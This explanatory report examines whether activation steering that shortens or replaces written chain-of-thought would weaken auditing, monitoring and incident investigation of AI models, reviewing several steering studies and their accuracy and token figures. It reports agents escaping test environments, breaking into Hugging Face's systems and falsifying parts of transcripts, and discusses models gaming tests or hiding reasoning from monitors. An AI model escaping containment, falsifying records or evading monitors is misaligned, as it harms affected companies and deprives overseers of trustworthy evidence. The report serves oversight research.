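# What oversight is lost when activation steering replaces written reasoning

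## Written reasoning, steering and monitoring: the background

A large language model can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). These steps often raise accuracy on problems with several parts, and they leave a record that people and automated systems can check for errors or bad intent. Activation steering changes how a model answers by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers have used it to raise accuracy on problems that usually call for written reasoning. If steering replaced the written steps, the people who rely on that record would have less to read.

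### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce their output one token at a time. A transformer first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using the previous layer's output at that position and earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

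These vectors are the activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes them as representing the current context, and uses the term "residual stream" for the representation that passes from one layer to the next. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what each layer computes, stay the same throughout.

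A model's fixed number of layers limits how many computing steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next token. Information moves in only two directions, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a 2026 paper on unread computation, calls "up" (from a layer to the one above it) and "right" (from earlier tokens to later ones). A result that Llama reaches at layer 20 can affect layer 21, at the same token or at any later one, but it cannot get back to layer 5, where many more layers would be left to process it.

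Writing removes this obstacle. Once the model has written a result as a token, that token enters at the first layer on the next pass, and all 32 layers can work on it. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer therefore gets 100 more passes through its layers, each starting from the results written so far. Text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading that text on this fact.

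Models vary widely in how much they can do without written reasoning. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps and solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

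### One problem, answered twice

Take a short word problem. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens, gives 15 pens to the library and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many pens does each class get?

A model asked to calculate (7 × 12 − 15) ÷ 3 might answer "23" directly or write out the steps: "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. 69 ÷ 3 = 23." To answer directly, it has to do the multiplication, subtraction and division in successive layers of a single pass. If it writes out the steps, it can do one operation, write the result, and start again from the first layer with that result as input for the next operation.

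The two transcripts give a reader very different amounts to check.

| What a reader might want to know | From the direct answer | From the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Only by solving the problem again | By following three sums |
| Did the model take account of the library's pens? | Only by inference from the final number | Yes, in the second sum |
| If the answer is wrong, where did the error enter? | Mostly guesswork | At the first sum that fails |
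| Did the model get the answer by some improper route? | No sign either way | Sometimes, if the model mentions it |

Suppose the model answers 22. A reader who knows the solution can tell from the direct answer that something went wrong, but not where. In the written reasoning, the reader might find "7 × 12 = 81" followed by two correct sums, and see that the error was in the multiplication.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. If the model has access to the teacher's files and copies 23 from the answer key, its direct answer looks the same as if it had done the arithmetic. Written reasoning might mention the key, which would let a reader catch the cheating even though the answer is correct. But it might instead show three sums that the model added after copying the number. Written steps are evidence about how a model reached its answer, and they can be incomplete or misleading.

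### What activation steering changes

The simplest and most common form of activation steering adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed at that layer for one token. The steering vector v is a list of numbers, the same length as h, that represents the direction in which to push h. The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The result, h', replaces h, and the later layers process it as if the model had computed it without steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same formula with labels for the layer and the token position.

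Suppose the vectors have three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and v = (0, 1, 0). Then α = 2 gives h' = (0.2, 1.0, 0.5), and α = −2 gives h' = (0.2, −3.0, 0.5). Real steering vectors usually change most of the numbers. Researchers commonly obtain v by averaging a model's activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtracting one average from the other.

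The formula does not specify when to add the vector. Some experimenters add it only as the model produces its first token, and others add it at every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that added the vector at layer 40 at every token of the response. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs came from α and not from chance. A run with α = 0 served as the control. Anyone who can run the model themselves can make the same comparison to see what steering did to a particular answer.

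*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for injecting vectors into a model while it runs, without updating its weights, though people sometimes use the word for any instruction in a prompt. The difference matters for oversight because a reader of the transcript can see an instruction such as "think step by step" but not a steering vector. If a steered and an unsteered model start from the same prompt, a reader may be unable to tell which transcript came from which model unless the operator has recorded the vector, the layer and the strength. Several groups have found that steering is fragile and that one fixed strength (α) often works poorly across different inputs.

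Steering can also have a lasting effect through training. Lu and colleagues trained a student copy of a model to match the next-token probabilities of a steered teacher copy. On one model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy over four mathematics competitions rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. The student then ran without steering. Its weights had changed, so it counts as a trained model, and someone inspecting it for an added vector would find none.

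### Monitors and the three jobs of oversight

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or activations to flag misconduct. Much monitoring work now concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual monitor is itself a language model, which reviews an agent's actions, its CoT or both. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the material available to it to detect a given property of a model's behaviour. It depends on the property as well as the model. For example, a monitor may easily detect that an agent has deleted a file but struggle to tell whether the agent meant to.

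*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for UK AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. It covers three parts of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after an incident.

An auditor tests a model before release for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Written reasoning can help auditors notice this, because it may include a comment that the scenario looks artificial.

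Monitoring a model in use has to be fast enough for someone to step in. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for a particular property in a model's activations. Above it are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and automated investigation, and then a human response. This system does not depend wholly on text, but its use of probes is not evidence that a probe could do the reviewing model's work.

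Investigators who arrive after an incident have to work from whatever records exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to Semafor, they had roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

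All of that was text. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The text was what the investigators had, though it was not wholly reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. If the agents had done the same things without writing down their reasoning, the messages and the record of actions would have remained, but much of the evidence about why the agents acted would have been missing.

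OpenAI said that its current CoT monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is the company's own estimate, and it applies to agents that wrote out their reasoning.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: activations, CoT, external actions, and communication between agents. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues call CoT the most informative monitoring signal at present, and judge that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up for CoT's decline.

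### The question, and three cases to keep apart

If a steered model reaches the accuracy that written reasoning would have given, which of the three jobs becomes harder, and by how much?

How much oversight is lost depends on what steering replaces. If the model would otherwise have written out its reasoning, the operator loses that text. An operator who would otherwise have asked for a direct answer loses no text, but the steered model can now solve harder problems without writing any more for the operator to read. This report is about the first case, so the right comparison is between a steered model and the same model reasoning in writing on the same problems.

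To measure the difference, researchers can give a monitor both sets of transcripts, allow it the same false alarm rate on each, and compare the share of misconduct it catches. Work on unsteered models suggests that the difference could be substantial. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to CoT do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor.

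Losing written reasoning is also likely to affect the three jobs unequally. An auditor has time to set α to zero, ask for written steps and compare the results, although the unsteered model may not behave as the steered one does. A monitor in use often has to decide before an action takes effect, so it cannot use reasoning that the model might have written under other settings. An investigator can try to rerun the model if the operator kept the settings and still has the model available. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either.

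None of this can be settled for "steering" as a whole, because the word covers three different effects on the text:

- Steering triggers written steps when it makes a model write out its reasoning although the prompt did not ask for any.
- Steering shortens written steps when the model still reasons in text but uses fewer tokens to do so.
- Steering skips written steps when it produces a better direct answer, so that whatever extra reasoning took place was unwritten.

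For the problem about the pens, a model in the first case would write all three sums. In the second it might write "84, 69, 23", and in the third only "23".

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, report that steering can bring about reasoning "without explicit CoT prompting". The phrase means only that the prompt didn't ask for reasoning; the steered model still wrote some. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems much like the one above, Llama-3.1-8B produced an average of 17 tokens when asked for a direct answer, 83 when steered from that same prompt, and 234 when asked to reason step by step. Steering therefore made the output longer than a direct answer but shorter than step-by-step reasoning.

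## Steering that makes a model write out its reasoning

Steering lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers on GSM8K from 17 tokens to 83 and raised its accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, not far below the 79.3% it reached with a step-by-step prompt. An operator could trim the longer text and keep the accuracy if the model solved the problems internally and the text was a by-product, but not if the model needed the text to reach the answer. He and colleagues present their result as evidence of a reasoning mechanism inside the model, but most of their measurements suggest that much of the accuracy gain came from writing out the text.

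### From two prompts to one feature

The method starts by contrasting a model's activations under two prompts. One told the model to answer directly without explanations, and the other asked it to think step by step. The researchers gave the model the same 1,000 questions from GSM8K's training set under both prompts and recorded the activations at one layer as it produced its first token.

They then passed these activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained tool that rewrites an activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. It has an encoder and a decoder:

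z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, z is the list of feature values, and φ is a function that sets most of them to zero. The decoder turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Each feature's column in W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space.

To find candidates, the researchers compared each feature's average value under the two prompts:

Δz_k = μ_k(CoT) − μ_k(direct)

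Here μ_k is the average value of feature k over all questions. They kept the features with the largest differences in either direction. Using the first token alone worked better than averaging over the whole output or taking each feature's maximum.

A large Δz_k shows only that a feature's activation changes with the prompt. The feature might respond to the wording of the instruction without affecting the answer. So the researchers steered with each candidate separately on held-out training questions and kept those that consistently helped. This left one feature for each of the two Llama models, five for each of two Qwen models (from Alibaba) and ten for each of two Gemma models (from Google).

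To switch a feature on, they added to its value before φ acts on it:

a'_k = a_k + α · E|a_k|

Here a_k is the value before φ, E|a_k| is its average size, and α is the strength, which was 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose a_k is −0.2 and its average size is 0.1. Steering raises it to −0.2 + 15 × 0.1 = 1.3. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, the feature goes from 0 (off) to 1.3. The researchers chose to add because multiplying the feature's value would have left it at 0.

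One problem remains. The decoder's copy of h is imperfect, so putting the decoded vector straight into the model would disturb much more than one feature. The researchers therefore decoded twice, with and without steering, and added only the difference to the original activation:

h' = h + (ĥ_steered − ĥ)

Any SAE error that appears in both copies cancels out. In the example, h' is h plus 1.3 times the feature's direction, which has the same form as h' = h + αv, with v taken from the decoder. The direction is the same for every question, but the amount added varies a little with the starting value of a_k. If a_k had started at 0.5, the feature would have risen to 2.0, an increase of 1.5.

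For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers did this at layer 19 of 32, and only while the model produced its first token.

### Accuracy and length together

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the model wrote. The last row is a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long written reasoning. Distilling means training one model to imitate another's output.

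| Model | Direct answer | Direct prompt, steered | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |
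| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 36.8% (66) | 74.8% (651) | 77.4% (694) |

All seven models became more accurate under steering, and each wrote between 4 and 40 times as much as in its direct answers. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to the length of a direct answer, with 53 tokens, but that is more than enough room to write out the three sums in the problem about the pens.

Compared with CoT prompting, steering reduces the amount of text by very different amounts across models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote about a fifth as much as under CoT, and its accuracy fell by 7 points. Gemma-3-12B wrote a little over half as much, and its accuracy fell by 22 points. The R1-distilled model wrote only 6% less, so a monitor would have almost as much text to read as under CoT. Gemma-3-4B wrote more than it did under CoT.

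The gains are large partly because of the baseline. The 24.5% score comes from a direct prompt that forbids explanations, which hampers the model, and much of steering's effect was to undo that instruction. The direct prompt for the Qwen models was stricter. They were told to answer in a single sentence with no reasoning, analysis or intermediate steps, and the prompt included the switch that turns off Qwen3's thinking mode. The steered Qwen models wrote out multi-step reasoning anyway.

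A steered model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, so a reviewer who checks only the prompt can be wrong about what the model was set up to do. But when the prompt asks for one sentence and the model writes a long worked solution, a careful reader of the transcript has reason to suspect that something other than the prompt influenced the response.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen features from the same layer did not have the same effect. He and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 26.1% over ten such runs and the output averaged 29 tokens. The chosen feature therefore has a specific effect, which appears in the first word of the output.

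### The first word of the answer

Without steering, the most likely first tokens for a GSM8K question were a dollar sign, "16" and "12", which are beginnings of an answer. Steering made "Let" the most likely first token, as in "Let's calculate".

Once the model has written "Let", a worked solution is a much more natural continuation than a bare number. The model can then write "7 × 12 = 84" with no further steering. On this account, steering changes which kind of answer the model begins, and the model reaches the result through the steps it writes.

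When the researchers applied the steering at later tokens, its effect weakened, which fits this account. With a single feature, the effect fell sharply after the first token and soon approached the unsteered level. With ten features, it faded more gradually, and the outputs were longer. A direct answer may end after about three tokens, so steering applied by then has little left to redirect.

Neither finding proves that steering works only through the first word. Steering at layer 19 also changes the activations in the layers above it, and later tokens can draw on those activations for the rest of the answer. A simple way to separate the two effects would be to start the answer with "Let", without steering, and measure how much of the gain remains. He and colleagues do not report this control.

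The title of the first version of their paper referred to reasoning "beyond" chain of thought, and the revised title refers to triggering it. The revised title suggests a more modest interpretation and better describes a model that still writes its steps. Readers who knew only the original title could easily have taken the work as evidence that models can do without the written steps.

"Reasoning" may also be the wrong name for the feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected SAE features that respond more strongly to reasoning text than to other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into text containing no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features. The remaining features failed other tests,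 such as whether they stayed active when a language model reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning. Ma and colleagues list "Let" as a possible cue, along with "Wait" and "But".

He and colleagues have a partial reply. Their Llama feature was more active under prompts such as "Explain how" and "Solve carefully" than under the direct prompt, so it does not depend on one particular wording. They also asked the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation, and the feature was then less active than under the direct prompt. The feature is therefore unlikely to be just a detector of step-by-step formatting. It could still represent something like the start of a worked solution. Suppressing a group of such features under CoT lowered accuracy without making the outputs short. For a monitor, what the feature represents matters less than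 the fact that the model produced text along with the accuracy.

### A probable length limit in the baseline

Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, seem to show that written reasoning is sometimes useless or even harmful. Guessing should score about 25%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 19.7% with CoT prompting and 41.9% when it answered directly. Qwen3-4B scored 18.8% with CoT and 32.8% without it, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 15.6% and 26.7%. The paper's explanation is that GPQA does not depend much on multi-step reasoning, which is also why steering does not help there.

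The token counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that outputs may have been cut off at 512 tokens, a common limit. Qwen3-4B's outputs averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, and Qwen3-0.6B's averaged 508 with a standard deviation of 18. Models do not naturally stop at almost the same length on every question. Llama-3.3-70B's CoT outputs also fit a limit of 512. They averaged 268 tokens on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 63, but 495 on GPQA, with a standard deviation of 41. The paper does not mention a limit. If there was one, a model that reached it would often have had no answer to grade, because the prompt asked for the final answer at the end.

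Two comparisons support this. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a reference page from the consultancy Accenture, lists a score of 50.5% for the same model with CoT on GPQA Diamond, the same subset of GPQA. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces the figure to Meta's model card. The R1-distilled model evidently had more room to write, since its CoT outputs on GPQA averaged 3,573 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% for direct answers to 42.9% with CoT, and to 41.4% with steering, which used 3,742 tokens. So when a model had room to finish, written reasoning improved accuracy on GPQA, and steering produced most of the same gain with slightly more text.

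The limit probably affected some of the GSM8K results too. Qwen3-4B's CoT outputs averaged 421 tokens with a standard deviation of 101, so a fair number of them would have reached 512. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, from which the researchers took logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Some of the model's CoT outputs on these puzzles must have run well past 512 tokens, and it scored 98.8%. The Qwen models' CoT scores on GSM8K may therefore be too low, so it is risky to read much into their near-tie with steering. The Llama figures look more reliable because those models' CoT outputs on GSM8K were mostly far shorter than 512 tokens.

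### Vectors from averaged activations

The idea of inducing chain of thought by steering is older than the SAE method. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, used a plain difference of averages. They gave a model about 300 questions, each with an instruction to think step by step and again with an instruction to answer immediately. For each question q they computed:

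v(q) = mean over tokens of a(q, CoT) − mean over tokens of a(q, direct)

The steering vector is the average of v(q) over all the questions. Computing it involves no SAE or feature selection, so the vector contains every average difference between the two kinds of output, including differences in length and style.

The vector was added either once, strongly, while the model processed the prompt, or weakly at every generated token. On GSM8K, Llama3 8B scored 73.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt, 79.2% with the single addition and 78.3% with the repeated additions. Across four benchmarks, both kinds of steering averaged 71.5%, compared with 69.8% for the prompt.

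These figures show that a vector can do as well as an instruction to reason, but the main results include no direct-answer baseline or token counts, so they don't show that a vector can replace the reasoning itself. The printed examples contain written steps. One asks how many people came when four schools each sent a girls' team and a boys' team, with five players and a coach per team. The unsteered Mistral model correctly counted six people per team, but then multiplied by four as if each school had sent only one team, and got 24. The steered model wrote "4 * (6 + 6)", then "4 * 12", and got the right answer, 48. A reader can find the unsteered model's mistake and check the steered model's correction line by line. The unsteered model wrote out steps too, which shows how much the low direct-answer scores elsewhere depend on telling models not to write steps.

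He and colleagues later reported token counts for a similar vector, built from activations at the last token of the prompt. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.4% on GSM8K using 88 tokens, while Gemma-3-4B reached only 16.2% using 46. Qwen3-4B barely changed, scoring 34.6% with steering and 34.5% without, using 32 tokens in both cases. Accuracy rose with the length of the text, except on BBH, where the vector raised Llama's accuracy by five points while its answers stayed at three tokens.

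Wang, Ma and Xu, in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, criticise linear steering with fixed vectors as rigid and unconstrained. They adjust the hidden states by optimisation instead, but their aim is still to elicit a written chain of thought.

### Vectors trained by reward

Steering vectors can be trained by reinforcement learning instead of derived by comparing prompts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) started with a vector of zeros, let the model attempt mathematics problems, and adjusted the vector to make correct solutions more likely, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% over six mathematics benchmarks without a vector and 42.9% with a trained vector at every layer, almost as much as the 43.8% from retraining the whole model.

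The most informative experiment for oversight used a single vector at the last layer. No layer comes after it, so the vector cannot trigger further computation in that pass and can only make some tokens more likely and others less. This vector alone raised the average to 29.4%, about half the gain from full training, so it must have worked by changing the model's choice of words.

The first word of the answer again mattered most. The vector mainly raised the probability that this word would be "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and simply wrote "To" after each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, roughly three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This control, which is missing for "Let", showed that text alone could produce most of the improvement.

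The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the favoured opening was "Step". When this model always chose its most probable token, writing "Step" by hand worked even better than the last-layer vector. The researchers suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps because it acts at every position.

Vectors in earlier layers are harder to explain. Several in the middle of Qwen2.5-Math-7B brought the average close to 40%, but their effects inside the model did not align with that of the last-layer vector. The vector at the next-to-last layer raised the probability of words such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution", possibly making it less likely to finish too soon. It also made line breaks and the marks that begin a Python comment more likely. These changes still concern what the model writes, but they do not rule out some improvement in how it processes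 each step.

An operator can use vectors trained on another model instead of training new ones. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But transfer is unreliable. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

### A base model steered by a thinking model

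The most elaborate system in this group applies different vectors at different moments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) paired base models with "thinking models", versions trained further to reason at length before answering. To find out what that training adds, they tried to rebuild the thinking model's performance from the base model and a few steering vectors.

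They first used an SAE with a deliberately small number of features to sort the sentences in the thinking model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. They then trained one vector per category to nudge the base model towards the token the thinking model would have chosen.

The resulting hybrid generates text one token at a time. Both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the SAE assigns the thinking model's activations to a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small network. The base model then generates the next token from the steered activations.

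With Qwen2.5-32B as the base and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the thinking model, the hybrid scored 95.5% on GSM8K. The base model alone scored 69.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, it recovered about 60%. Across four pairs whose thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered an average of 76%, with steering at roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled thinking models, the average was 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead have captured the distilled models' skills badly.

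The gains from steering depend on both the choice of category and the trained vectors. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full system recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 together. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than their base models.

The hybrid still writes out its reasoning. In one MATH500 problem, it has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. It writes out the quadratic's values at the ends and middle of the interval and makes an estimate. It then checks the estimate, finds it too low, tries particular values and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model gets the problem wrong. An investigator could follow the hybrid's whole solution,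 including the error it corrected.

The transcript doesn't give the reason for each turn in the reasoning. The decision to check the estimate came partly from a second model, the thinking model, whose activations were never turned into text. An operator could make up for some of this by logging each steered token with its category and strength. The log would show, for example, where the system pushed the base model towards checking, but not what in the thinking model's activations led to that choice.

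### What would count as replacing the text

In all four lines of work, the steered models wrote out their steps, and the experiments that varied the text or the first word mostly suggest that the writing produced the gain. To show that steering can replace written reasoning, an experiment would have to keep the model from writing its steps. For example, researchers could steer Llama-3.1-8B at the first token and then force it to give its final answer immediately. If it still scored near 73%, it would have done the reasoning without writing it out, whereas a fall back towards 24.5% would show that the gain came from the 83 tokens of text.

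The existing results also don't show how useful the shorter text is as evidence for a monitor. Llama-3.3-70B writes 268 tokens under CoT and 53 when steered. Some of the missing 215 tokens may only have restated the question, which a monitor doesn't need. Others may have included a check, a doubt or a remark about where a number came from. Token counts don't show which kind of text was lost, and GSM8K contains no misconduct for a monitor to find.

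## Steering that shortens or skips the written steps

Models trained to reason at length often keep writing after they have found the answer. They restate it, check it and try other methods. Operators pay for every token, so they have a practical reason to steer models towards writing less. In a few other experiments, steering raises accuracy on short logic problems while the model writes no steps.

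### A vector from long and short solutions

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a vector that makes reasoning models write shorter solutions. For each of 50 benchmark questions, they collected a long solution from the model itself and a short one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model instructed to use mathematics and as little English as possible.

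In one of the pairs, the problem is to add three quadratic functions. The long solution, at 603 tokens, copies out the functions, adds the coefficients with a running commentary, and then adds them all again as a double-check. The short solution, at 251 tokens, groups the like terms and adds them once.

The researchers ran the model on each question followed by one of its solutions, and recorded the activation at the last token:

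v = average over questions of [h(question + short solution) − h(question + long solution)]

They then added γv at one layer for every token the model generated, where γ is the strength. The two solutions in a pair differ in the amount of English, the restatement, the second check and the author, and v includes all of these differences. The operator can adjust only γ, so they cannot reduce the restatement and keep the checks.

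If γ is too small, nothing much changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Azizi and colleagues set a limit using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ p') ≤ ε, with ε = 0.001

Here p and p' are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. To turn this into a limit on γ, the researchers estimated two quantities. One is a, the amount by which the model's scores for the next token change per unit of steering. The other is L, which measures how quickly that rate itself changes. For a vector of length one, they derived

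KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

When L is negligible, only the first term matters, and the largest safe strength is 2√ε/a, or about 0.32 when a = 0.2. The strengths used ranged from 0.275 to 0.50.

The limit is less strict than it seems. The estimate of a is a median over 50 activations, so about half of them respond more strongly than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to each token separately, so small changes add up. If every token of a 4,000-token solution used the full allowance, the divergence for the whole text would be about 4, and a typical unsteered solution would be roughly 55 times less probable under steering. The limit helps keep the text fluent, but it can't guarantee that the model will still write down a particular check or doubt.

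The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens.

| Model | MATH500, unsteered | MATH500, steered | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 88.8% (3,984) | 89.0% (1,543) | 88.6% (1,080) | 88.6% (536) |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 89.2% (3,554) | 89.2% (2,353) | 89.1% (2,610) | 89.3% (850) |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8% (4,508) | 94.2% (2,222) | 96.5% (1,530) | 96.4% (830) |

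Steering removed between 34% and 67% of the tokens and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The vector also works outside the benchmark it was built on. With a vector built on GSM8K, the Qwen model averaged 1,631 tokens on MATH500 and scored 88.8%.

The largest saving is partly due to a long baseline. The R1-distilled Llama model wrote 2,610 tokens per GSM8K problem in this experiment, but only 694 in the tests by He and colleagues, where it was also less accurate. The steered output, at 850 tokens, is longer than the 694-token baseline. How much text an operator loses to steering therefore depends a good deal on how the model was set up.

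A prompt can sometimes shorten written reasoning about as much as a steering vector does, and unlike the vector, it appears in the transcript. Azizi and colleagues compared their vector with Chain of Draft, a prompt that tells the model to keep each step to five words at most. On GSM8K, the Qwen model wrote 550 tokens with the prompt and 536 with the vector. On MATH500, the Llama model mostly failed to follow the prompt and wrote 3,028 tokens, compared with 2,353 under steering.

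### Which sentences disappear

Two pairs of transcripts from QwQ-32B show what steering removed. The first problem asks for the larger of two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. Without steering, the model wrote 1,761 tokens. After solving a quadratic equation and getting 18, it multiplied 16 by 18 more than once and used three more methods: factoring the equation, taking the square root of 288 and listing products of even numbers. It also wrote that 18 might be too small, because "often in these problems they expect maybe higher numbers".

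With steering, the model wrote 788 tokens. It solved the same equation, checked the result once and tried factoring. It no longer tried the other methods or remarked on what the problem's authors expect.

Steering shortened the response to the second problem, about an infinite sum, from 4,283 tokens to 1,581. The unsteered model tried a second derivation, ran into two divergent series, worked out why and returned to its first method. It also tested its answer by adding up the first terms. The steered model considered a numerical test but didn't carry it through. Azizi and colleagues describe the steered text as free of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", but both words appear in both of their steered examples, so steering made self-checks rarer but didn't eliminate them.

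Of these losses, restatement matters least to a monitor, although it can reveal that the model misread the question. Repeated checks help a reader find errors, but the fourth check of a correct product adds little. Doubts and alternatives are more valuable. In a coding agent's transcript, a plan to cheat would probably appear as an alternative to doing the work, and a remark about what the tests expect could be the first sign of it. The remark about "higher numbers" is the same kind of sentence, though it is harmless in a mathematics problem.

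Another method, SEAL, targets such sentences directly. According to Azizi and colleagues, its developers labelled segments of reasoning as execution, reflection or transition, and built a vector that suppresses the last two. On MATH500, SEAL cut the Qwen model's output from 3,984 tokens to 2,661, with accuracy at 89.4%. A reader can still follow the calculation but sees less of what the model considered and rejected.

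For mathematics problems, the accuracy figures suggest that most of the deleted text was unnecessary for the answer. It may still have been useful for oversight, because monitors typically do better with longer chains of thought. None of these experiments ran a monitor on the shortened text.

### Steering that leaves the reasoning in place

Some work that seems to put reasoning into a vector turns out to leave the written steps where they were. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, start from an equation about attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. When a model writes its answer after a chain of thought, the output of one attention unit is

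o' = o + μ(c − o)

Here o is the output the unit would give without the written steps, c is its output from the written steps alone, and μ is the share of its attention that goes to those steps. The steps therefore shift the unit's output by μ(c − o), and Wu and colleagues conclude that a vector can carry the information in a chain of thought.

The equation is correct, but it describes one problem at a time. In the problem about the pens, c depends on the tokens "84" and "69", which the model has already written. A vector averaged over 3,000 problems can only carry what the problems have in common, such as a way of setting out a solution, so it can't contain "84" or "69".

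Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of steering vector. They computed one from the difference between the model's activations with and without the written steps. They trained the other so that a copy of the model that saw no steps would match a copy that did. That training comes close to replacing the text, but in the test they added each vector while the model reasoned step by step, as the baseline model also did, so the steered outputs still contain written reasoning.

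The trained vector raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 74.6% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 56.4% to 60.4% on average over four test sets. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.6 points on average. The researchers tested the layers one by one and reported results for the best one, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

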